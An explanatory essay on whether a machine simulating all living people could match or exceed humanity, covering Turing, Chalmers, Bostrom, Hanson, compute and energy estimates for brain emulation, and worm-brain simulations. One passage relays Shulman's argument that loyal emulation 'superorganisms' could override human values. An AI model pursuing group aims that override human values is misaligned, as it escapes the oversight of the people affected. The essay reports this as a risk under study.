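# Would a machine that simulates every human be more capable than humanity, and can human minds be simulated at all?

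## The argument and what "simulating every human" means

Computers can simulate weather, traffic and the strain on a bridge. Whether they could also simulate a human mind is an old question in philosophy and computer science, and a small number of neuroscientists now work on it directly. The answer bears on how capable machines could become. If someone claims that no machine will ever do a certain task, a general reply is that some person can do it, and a machine that could simulate that person could do it too. By the same argument, a machine large enough to simulate everyone alive at once could do whatever humanity can do, and probably more.

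When computers were new, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) collected claims that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He said people usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all ugly and useful for one narrow purpose. He attributed much of this narrowness to small storage, because a machine with very little memory cannot behave in many different ways.

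That answers a bad reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that a machine can do anything on the list. Turing gave a positive argument a year later, in his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can replace any other calculating machine by working out what that machine would print and printing it. So if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged three conditions. First, calculation must be able to predict the brain's behaviour in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. Second, the computer must have enough speed and storage, and Turing thought this would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one then running at Manchester. Third, someone must write the program, and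 nobody knew how. He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars but has too little paper and doesn't know what to write. Even so, he refused to reassure listeners that machines could never imitate some human trait, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

### From one mind to all of them

Turing was talking about one brain at a time. The version for everyone has four steps.

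1. A machine can simulate any one human mind.
2. If so, a large enough machine can simulate all human minds at once.
3. A machine that simulates all human minds at once can do whatever humanity can do.
4. If that machine also has some advantage that humanity lacks, it can do more.

"Humanity" here means all living people taken as one system, with their bodies, tools and institutions. A system's "capability" is the set of tasks it can complete with a specified amount of time, resources and access to the world.

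If the first three steps are true, it follows that a large enough machine could match humanity. But the steps themselves are mostly claims about the world rather than logic. Step 1 is entirely a claim about the world, because it depends on how brains work, what computers can calculate, and whether a mind is anything besides the working of a brain.

Step 2 does not follow from logic alone, because being able to simulate each person does not guarantee being able to simulate everyone together. Any guest in a hotel can have the best room, for example, but they can't all have it at once. The step holds because one person's simulation uses up nothing that the next one needs except hardware, and engineers can add hardware. The number of people is finite, so the total hardware needed is finite too, though whether anyone could build and power it depends on how much computing the simulations need.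 As Turing pointed out in the radio talk, imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer.

The simulated people would also have to communicate with one another, because eight billion simulations running in isolation would leave out the interactions that are part of humanity. Once they do communicate, it hardly matters whether the whole system counts as one machine. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) remarked that if communication is tight enough, the choice between one machine and several is a matter of definition.

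Step 3 is part definition and part claim. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, so a machine that simulates every engineer produces every engineer's drawings, but it does not pour concrete. Turing made a similar distinction when he said his universal computer could replace any rival calculating machine, but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. So step 3 holds for tasks whose product is information, and for other tasks only if the machine has the same access to bodies, tools and laboratories as people have. The definition of capability includes that condition, since without it the comparison would mostly measure differences in physical access.

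For step 4, let H be the set of tasks that humanity can complete under stated conditions, and M the set that the machine can complete under the same conditions. The first three steps imply that every task in H is also in M (H ⊆ M). If the machine has an advantage that lets it complete at least one task outside H, without losing any inside it, then H is a proper subset of M, which is all "more capable" means here. The logic is trivial, but whether the machine would have such an advantage is an open question. Speed is the obvious candidate because capability includes a time limit, so designing a vaccine in a week is a different task from designing one in a year.

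AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, gives further reasons a machine might surpass human minds. Energy supply and skull size constrained the brain but need not constrain a machine, and machines are easier to copy and edit. The project also quotes a comparison that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times. This compares the speed of components rather than of thought, and a computer may need many ticks to model one neuron firing. People can already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, and a machine could at best do these faster or more cheaply.

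### Why one simulated person is not enough

The argument is harder to make from a single simulated genius because, as AI Impacts notes, no single brain matches the best human at every task. The existence of brains therefore does not by itself prove that one brain-sized system could. A brain may only have room for the training of one career. If so, a machine that could take up any career would have to store much more than a brain does, and might cost much more.

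The proof relies on the whole population because, for any task, it contains the person who does it best. AI Impacts counts only the labour of the person who does the task, not the upkeep of the species, so humanity can do any task as well as its most proficient member, using only that member's time. A fair comparison would treat the machine the same way. If a person answers a question about tax law, we don't count the resources needed to maintain the rest of humanity, so if the machine answers it, we shouldn't count the computation needed to simulate all eight billion people.

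Humanity also completes tasks that no member could complete alone, such as running a national railway, so surpassing humanity is harder than surpassing any individual. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) uses the more familiar individual standard, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". A machine could meet that standard by beating every physicist at physics and every lawyer at law, and still get through less work in a year than all of them together. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines. The argument from simulation does not depend on an explosion, since a machine that matched humanity and never improved would satisfy its first three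 steps.

### Simulation and emulation

Much of the argument depends on what counts as simulating someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever internal process. An emulation does this by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Emulation is therefore one kind of simulation, though most simulations are not emulations.

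The "chosen level" might be whole neurons, parts of neurons, or molecules. Researchers don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation requires. A whole-brain emulation is an emulation of a complete brain, built from measurements of its structure and activity. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

They illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to reconstruct the writer's brain.

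The example also shows that "same outputs for the same inputs" comes in degrees. The diary model matches its author on questions close to the diary and goes wrong elsewhere. A simulation that matched her on every possible input would also get the childhood question right, whatever went on inside it. The important question about any simulation is therefore how wide a range of inputs it matches the original on. Emulation is one way to get a wide range, since a model that behaves like the original for the same reasons is more likely to match it in untested situations.

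A brain model can qualify as an emulation and still predict the real brain badly. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons present, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, but they treat faithfulness as a separate measurement.

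### Three readings of "every human"

Taken most literally, "simulating every human" means copying each of the roughly eight billion people alive. The machine would hold a model of each person that answers as that person would, with the same memories, habits and grudges. Because a diary leaves so much about a person undetermined, copying probably requires emulating each person's brain from a detailed scan.

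Simulating an equal population is much less demanding than copying every living person. The machine runs as many simulated people as there are living ones, with the same spread of abilities, but none of them has to be anyone in particular. For example, it could simulate a heart surgeon exactly as good as a particular one in Lagos, but without her childhood. It might be enough to scan a modest number of people, vary the scans, and then train the simulated people in different professions.

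Simulating every human can also mean only matching humanity's output, such as its proofs, designs, diagnoses and songs, by any process. Pocket calculators reproduced the work of arithmetic clerks without simulating the clerks. Matching humanity's output still counts as simulation in the sense defined above, but the target is humanity as one system and the inputs are the tasks people set themselves.

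The claim about capability requires only an equal population or equal output. A system's capability is the set of tasks it can complete, and whether it has completed a task depends on what it delivers. If a machine plans an operation as well as a surgeon does, it makes no difference whether the machine has her memories, someone else's, or none. Copying each person would therefore be sufficient for the claim but not necessary. If no one ever scans a living person's brain in enough detail, that would rule out copying each person, but it would not refute the capability claim. To refute it, a critic would have to find something that people produce and that no machine could produce by any method.

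Some tasks can only be done by particular people. For example, one old man may be the only person who knows where he buried a key, and only his signature will sell his house. A simulated population equal to humanity but not made of copies of actual people would not include him. These limits seem to be more about private information and legal standing than ability, and he could tell the machine where the key is. Still, a defender of the argument should concede that, without such copies, the claim that the machine can do "whatever humanity can do" is slightly too strong.

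### Chalmers's argument from emulation

None of this gets started unless a machine can simulate at least one mind. The philosopher David Chalmers offered a careful defence of that step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and reasons from three premises:

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
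- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes (iv) that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless something stops people from using the ability, such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI.

Chalmers supports the first premise with biology, since every organ, including the brain, appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. The third is close to true by definition, because an emulation replicates approximate patterns of behaviour and Chalmers stipulates that behaviour is the only measure of intelligence. The second premise is the most open to doubt. It rests mainly on the claim that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and so can reproduce any machine built out of them. This claim concerns what is possible in principle and leaves open how anyone would obtain the measurements or pay for the computing.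 Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), was a little sceptical of that and kept to a timescale of centuries.

Critics have attacked each premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block accepted that one could, but doubted that it would have a mind. Chalmers answers Searle and Block with his stipulation about behaviour, and the same answer works for capability, which also depends on what a system does. He replies to Penrose that an AI does not have to be a computer. If the brain uses some quantum process that no algorithm captures, engineers could build a device that uses it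 too. This reply preserves Chalmers's conclusion but weakens the argument about all of humanity, because adding more ordinary computers would no longer be enough to get from one mind to eight billion.

Other commentators objected that intelligence depends on having a body and a culture. Chalmers replied that the physical and cultural surroundings can be simulated too, with more computation. That seems right about intelligence, but it only partly settles whether the simulation would be as capable as humanity, because a chemist in a simulated laboratory gets simulated results, which are only as accurate as the chemistry the programmers put in.

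Chalmers also denies that emulation alone leads beyond human intelligence. Past a certain point, improving a brain emulation only makes it more accurate, so any gain has to come from faster hardware, large clusters of emulations, or changes to the emulated brains. This is why step 4 includes an added advantage.

Three positions in the philosophy of mind bear indirectly on the first step. Physicalism is the view that minds are wholly physical. A physicalist can still reject the step by agreeing with Penrose that the brain does something physical that no computer can do. Dualism is the view that minds have a non-physical part or non-physical properties, and a dualist can accept the step. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for the strong form, in which something non-physical affects behaviour in a way no machine could emulate, but he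 thinks the matter is not entirely settled. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together rather than on what it is made of. A functionalist will expect a good enough emulation to have a mind, and someone who rejects functionalism may not, but they can agree on which tasks the emulation would complete.

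## Eight billion simulated people compared with humanity

Suppose the first step holds, and engineers have scanned everyone and built a machine that simulates every living person. The four steps leave out details that determine how much more than humanity the machine could do and what hardware it would need.

### When the machine only equals humanity

In the simplest version, the machine has no advantage over humanity. Each simulated person thinks as fast as a living one, knows the same things, and can use equally good bodies, tools and laboratories. The machine therefore completes the same tasks as humanity in the same time. If a living team needs ten years to develop a drug, the simulated team does too.

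The machine has to run in real time because many tasks have deadlines. Simulated pilots running at half speed couldn't land an aeroplane, although simulated mathematicians could still prove their theorems eventually. The condition about physical access probably matters even more, since nurses, bricklayers and farmers do a large part of humanity's work. The simulated people could hire living people to do physical work, but then humanity would be compared with the machine and humanity combined, which can undoubtedly do whatever humanity can.

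The comparison also needs two separate worlds. If simulated and living chemists share the same laboratories, each group gets less bench time than it would alone. A fair comparison therefore gives the machine its own set of laboratories, identical to humanity's.

A machine might match humanity's output with fewer than eight billion simulated people. Fewer than half of living people hold a paid job. Many of the others do useful unpaid work, such as bringing up children, but newborns don't, and humanity needs newborns mainly because its workers age and die. A machine whose simulated workers stayed forty years old could do without them. This would reduce the cost by perhaps half, which is minor compared with the other uncertainties about cost.

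### Speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to be far more capable than people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Eight billion people simulated in real time would be none of these, because they would not exceed humanity. But the machine's owners could develop it towards any of the three.

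An emulation could think much faster than a person. Bostrom calculates that one running ten thousand times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and typically run about a thousand times faster than a person.

However, running one person a thousand times faster takes at least a thousand times as much computing per second, so a machine that can run 8.3 billion people in real time could instead run 8.3 million people at a thousand times normal speed. The total amount of thinking per day would be the same. The smaller, faster population would be better at long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and worse at anything that needs eight billion points of view.

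Simulated people who think very fast would also find communication over long distances slow. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. Someone who thinks a million times faster than normal would experience that as more than eighteen hours, and would wait as long again for a reply. A machine this fast would have to be in one place, or the people in it would have to work in groups that seldom talk to one another.

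### Copying, rest and shared memory

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists several advantages digital minds would have over biological ones besides faster hardware. They include self-improvement (better algorithms, new mental modules, altered motivation), cooperation (copying, perfect cooperation, better communication, transfer of skills), and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The self-improvements would move the machine towards quality superintelligence, but they require someone to understand a mind well enough to improve it, which goes well beyond being able to run one.

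Copying requires no such understanding. Training a heart surgeon takes about fifteen years, and humanity has to repeat that training for every surgeon, whereas the machine can train one and copy the result. It can also choose whom to copy. Hanson expects competition to fill his economy with copies of perhaps a few hundred unusually productive people, because an employer who can hire a copy of the best tax lawyer in the world has little reason to hire the second best.

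The weakness of this plan is that copies make the same mistakes. If *n* people each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging a hundred people's estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth. At ρ = 0.5 it cuts the variance only to about half, so the average is about as accurate as that of two independent people. The errors of copies of a single person would presumably be even more correlated. This hardly matters for work with a known method, such as a standard operation. But in science nobody knows in advance which hunch is right, so a machine full of copies could be worse than humanity at some tasks, and step 4 fails if the machine loses any task that humanity can do. The safe course is to keep the whole varied population and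 add copies to it.

An accurate emulation of a brain that gets tired will also get tired, so it could not simply give up sleep. The operators could instead save a rested mind on Monday morning and restart it from that point whenever it tires. If the restarted copy works twenty-four hours a day, it works three times as long as a person who works eight. But each restart erases what the copy has learned since the save. Hanson describes short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, that split off to do a job of a few hours, report the result and then end or retire. That arrangement suits proofreading better than research that builds on itself for months, and whether it is decent to treat simulated people this way is a separate question.

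Sharing memory is harder still, because two brains store the same fact in different patterns of synapses. Nobody could paste one person's knowledge of Portuguese into another's emulation without first working out how each brain encodes it. Merging copies that split from one original an hour ago might be easier, since they differ only slightly, but no one has shown how to do it. Sharing could be trivial for simulations that work differently inside from a brain. For instance, all users of a language model already draw on the same set of learned numbers.

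### Would eight billion simulated people act together?

A sceptic may say that the simulated population would have the same national, religious and personal conflicts as the living one, and that calling it "a machine" does not make it a single agent with a plan.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the machine equals humanity, since real people quarrel too. Part of the disagreement is about the word "can". What humanity can do could mean anything its members could bring about if they all agreed, which might include ending most wars, or only what they would actually agree to attempt. Either meaning is defensible, provided the critic applies the same one to both the machine and humanity.

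The objection weakens the claim that better coordination would make the machine more capable than humanity. The case for that claim comes largely from Carl Shulman, who argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. An owner could test an emulation for loyalty in many staged situations, copy the one that passes, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values drift. Such a group would spend much less than a human firm on contracts, audits and guards. Shulman thought this could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but that it also raised the risk of such groups overriding human values.

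His argument is about competition between groups, so it implies well-coordinated teams rather than one harmonious population. Several superorganisms could fight each other more effectively than nations do now. The method also relies on running many copies of a few loyal originals, which makes their errors more correlated. So a machine could be as varied as humanity or as united as a superorganism, but it would have trouble being both.

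### Thinking faster than the world moves

Most knowledge about the world comes from observing it, and a chemical reaction takes as long for a fast thinker as for a slow one. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of constraint, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when only part of a program speeds up. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

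1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If people spend nine years of a ten-year project thinking, writing and calculating, and one year waiting for experiments, *p* is 0.9. Simulated staff who think ten times faster would cut the nine years to about eleven months and finish the project in 1.9 years, which is 5.3 times faster. At a thousand times faster, the thinking takes a little over three days and the project finishes 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster, because the year of experiments remains. If experiments take up half the project, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed.

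Defenders of the machine can answer that the year of experiments is not fixed. Someone with centuries of subjective time to plan an experiment would probably run fewer useless ones, and halving the experiments would raise the limit from ten to twenty. A laboratory can also run many trials side by side, and where scientists know the underlying laws well, as in much of engineering, a calculation can replace a test. These points seem right, and they show that Amdahl's law gives the limit for a fixed way of working rather than for research in general. But some waits remain however good the planning is, such as the ten years it takes to find out whether a vaccine still protects people after ten years.

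The limit applies to the time one project takes. Running more projects at once requires more laboratories, and in this comparison the machine has no more of them than humanity does. If the world's laboratories are already busy, faster thinking improves the choice of experiments but doesn't increase their number. The machine could design and build new laboratories, but at first physical processes such as the setting of concrete would limit how fast it could build them.

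Other work can be sped up but is hard to divide. The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs, a thousand make about half a million, and 8.3 billion make about 3.4 × 10¹⁹. Organisations deal with this through hierarchies and written rules, which slow work down and cause misunderstandings. A long proof is also hard to divide, because nobody can start on the last step before someone has found the middle. Extra people hardly help with such work, but extra speed does, so the machine's owners might prefer 8.3 million fast people to 8.3 billion slow ones for some purposes.

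These objections don't refute step 4, since finishing the ten-year project in two years is already beyond humanity's reach. They do show that it is an exaggeration, though a common one, to say that a population thinking a million times faster would make a million years of scientific progress every year. In any field that depends on slow experiments, progress could be closer to ten times faster.

### What large teams of AI agents have done so far

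Nobody can yet run a thousand simulated scientists, but companies run many copies of language models at once as "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on their own using computers and tools. These agents give some early evidence of how much copying and speed help in research, although they don't simulate particular people.

According to gentic.news's summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, agents running Anthropic's model Claude recovered 97 percent of a performance gap in one AI-safety project, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents used over 800 hours of computing, which cost about $18,000. If the two people worked forty hours each, the agents had about ten times as long, so the result does not measure skill per hour. It also does not show what a hundred times as many agents would have achieved, because it covers only one effort of one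 size. The project also had a numerical score, which much of science lacks. Such a score makes it easy for many workers to try things separately and keep what works.

The same summary reports a test of judgement in which models proposed the next step in a research session already in progress. The best model in November 2025 proposed a better step than the human researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and the best model in April 2026 did so in 64 percent. People still seemed better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. If a shortage of that judgement limits research, more copies of a worker who lacks it will mostly produce more work on the wrong problems.

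Amdahl's law can already be seen at Anthropic. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still set the direction. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the work still done at human speed is at most 1 percent of the original total, and a thousandfold gain only if it is at most 0.1 percent. Checking code takes more than 1 percent of most programmers' time, so machines would have to do nearly all the checking as well.

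AI has progressed quickly at research that needs only a computer. The CORE-Bench test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This work requires no laboratory experiments, so it belongs to the part of science that can speed up under Amdahl's law.

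### The computing for one brain

The computing power needed to simulate eight billion people depends on how much one person requires, and estimates of that differ enormously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

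Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods. One counts the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another method takes the computing power that machines already use to do the job of one part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which suggests a limit on how much it can compute. The fourth estimates the amount of communication inside the brain and compares it with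 that inside computers.

Zanichelli and colleagues work with a much higher figure, about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith asks how much computing power it takes to do the brain's tasks by any method, which corresponds to equal output, while Zanichelli and colleagues are concerned with emulation. The computing power this requires depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model of neurons that send simple pulses, 10²² for one that follows electrical activity inside each neuron, and 10²⁵ for one that adds the cell's chemistry. Since researchers don't know which level is enough, the range for emulation covers at least seven powers of ten.

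### The computing for everyone

Simulating 8.3 billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and at 10¹⁹ each it would take 8.3 × 10²⁸. These totals can be compared with the capacity of all the specialised AI chips in the world, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, measures in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

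Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running in data centres. Everything sold would together provide 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough to simulate 20 million people on Carlsmith's figure or 2,000 on Zanichelli and colleagues' figure.

| Computing per brain | Whole population | People the chips sold by end-2025 could run | Power for everyone, chips alone |
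|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 20 million | 5.8 terawatts |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 8.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s | 2,000 | 58,000 terawatts |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's "unlikely" level) | 8.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s | 20 | 5.8 million terawatts |

Epoch AI's sales figures imply that the stock had grown to about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and its findings page, *AI chips*, puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times over a year. Together these suggest a stock of about 31 million by mid-2026, which raises the two populations to about 31 million and 3,000.

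All these numbers are rough, not just the brain estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about 1.5 times in either direction. It also compares chips by their peak rate on 8-bit numbers, which for an H100 is about twice its rate on 16-bit numbers. It notes that this choice usually makes little difference to the ratio between chips, but the choice matters a lot for a brain simulation. Detailed models of neurons often use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and an H100 performs only about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If emulations needed that precision, the school of 2,000 would shrink to about 130. Neither brain estimate comes with an agreed precision, so the numbers can't be properly corrected for this.

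Peak rates also overstate what the hardware delivers in practice. An Nvidia GB300 running the language model Kimi K3 delivered about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated for it, according to a check reported by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

### Memory and electricity

A computer has to store a brain as well as run it. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits for each, to record what it connects, how strongly, and where. That comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes. Allowing for error, 1 to 3 petabytes per person seems reasonable, or 8 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ bytes for 8.3 billion people.

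Memory may limit emulation more than arithmetic does. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain takes about 26,000 of them, even if a single one could do the calculations. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could hold only about 750 brains. Disks are far cheaper, but if each neuron fires about once a second, the computer has to read most of those 2 petabytes every second, and disks are too slow for that. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists memory capacity among the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

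A machine that only had to match humanity's output might avoid much of this, because it could do a surgeon's work by some other process and would not need to store her synapses. Even if the machine ran emulations, it could copy them from a few hundred originals, keeping one full record of each original and storing only the changes in each copy. Newer chips are also improving faster in this respect than in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and links between chips, grew 4.6 times in the year that computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

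Present chips are far less energy-efficient than the brain. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists the H100 at 700 watts, while a brain uses about 20. All living people's brains together use about 170 gigawatts. On Carlsmith's figure, the chips for 8.3 billion simulated people would draw 5.8 terawatts. A data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be nearly 12 terawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 on average. On the 10¹⁹ figure, the total would be about 116,000 terawatts, or two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so no one could run that machine on this planet with chips like today's.

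The lower estimate is less remote. If the stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would reach 8.3 billion H100-equivalents in about 2032. The higher estimate requires ten thousand times as many, which would take about ten more years at that rate. But at the $25,000 that Epoch AI lists for an H100, 8.3 billion would cost about $200 trillion, roughly two years of the world's economic output. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that computing can keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years without an economic transformation. Cheaper and more efficient chips would help. Carlsmith's figure is for a program that nobody has written, so better software would help too.

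## The worm and the fly: simulations of whole small brains

The obvious first step towards simulating eight billion people is to simulate one very small brain. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary laptop to model. In 1986, the biologist John White and his colleagues published a map of the worm's neurons and synapses, which neuroscientists call a connectome. The work took fifteen years and included tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. Forty years after the map was published, nobody has produced an emulation of the worm that researchers in the field accept.

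The 1986 map was a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) and 2,000 contacts with muscles. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) pointed out a major gap in the map of the nerve cord, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Even for this worm, a model of the species is not a copy of any particular animal, because as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

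### What the wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons touch and how many synapses join them. To run a simulation, a programmer also needs to know whether each neuron excites or inhibits the next, how strongly, and how fast. Anatomy often doesn't reveal these things. The worm's neuron AFD, for example, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) with the opposite effect.

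Peptides cause a second problem, because they can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that share no synapse with the sender. The worm makes more than 300 kinds, and researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptides and matching receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included peptides. Connections also change with experience, as when a worm learns to approach a smell it has encountered with food, but a map made from a dead worm shows them at only one moment.

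The map also doesn't give the electrical properties of each cell. To measure them directly, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's outer layer and record from one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began building a simulated worm in 2011, had such measurements for only a few of the channels that carry current through the cell membrane, and estimated the rest from related channels in other animals.

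### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how much the missing information matters. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under a focused beam of light and glow when active. They held 113 worms still, triggered one neuron every thirty seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head for up to forty minutes per worm. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

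Next they simulated the same experiment from the anatomy, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection, gene activity to set its sign, and standard assumptions about timing. The real neurons tended to respond more where the simulation predicted a large response. But over all pairs, the simulation's R², which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

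To find out why, they let a computer choose the sign and strength of every wired connection to best fit the measurements. Agreement improved but stayed poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for releasing peptides and some other signals outside synapses. Signals in the mutants followed the wiring somewhat better than in normal worms, though still not well. Fifty-three pairs of neurons tested as connected in normal worms and as unconnected in mutants, so these pairs probably communicate without a wire.

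The altered worms were unhealthy and crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, and their signals may be abnormal too. Wrong assumptions about timing could also explain part of the mismatch. But many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no response at all, a conflict with the map that is visible without any simulation.

I would be a mistake to read this as showing that a worm can't be simulated.

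The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, so experimenters can collect at least some of the information the anatomical map lacks, provided they have only 302 neurons to study and plenty of worms.

### Worm models with a body

In OpenWorm's simulation, signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, signals run both ways, so the input to the sensory neurons changes as the simulated body moves. The body has 96 muscles and moves in real time, and the worm zigzags towards food much as a living one does.

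BAAIWorm divides each neuron into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and models 14 types of ion channel. But it includes only 136 neurons, or 45 percent of the worm's total. Its makers checked five of these individually against electrical recordings and assigned parameter values to the others by function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is partly due to the fitting. When they deleted the neurons' branches, the simulated worm moved forward less well. The fitted model therefore relies on branches, but a simpler model fitted without them from the start might also have crawled.

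Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about twenty seconds. If the error kept falling with more data at the rate they measured, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

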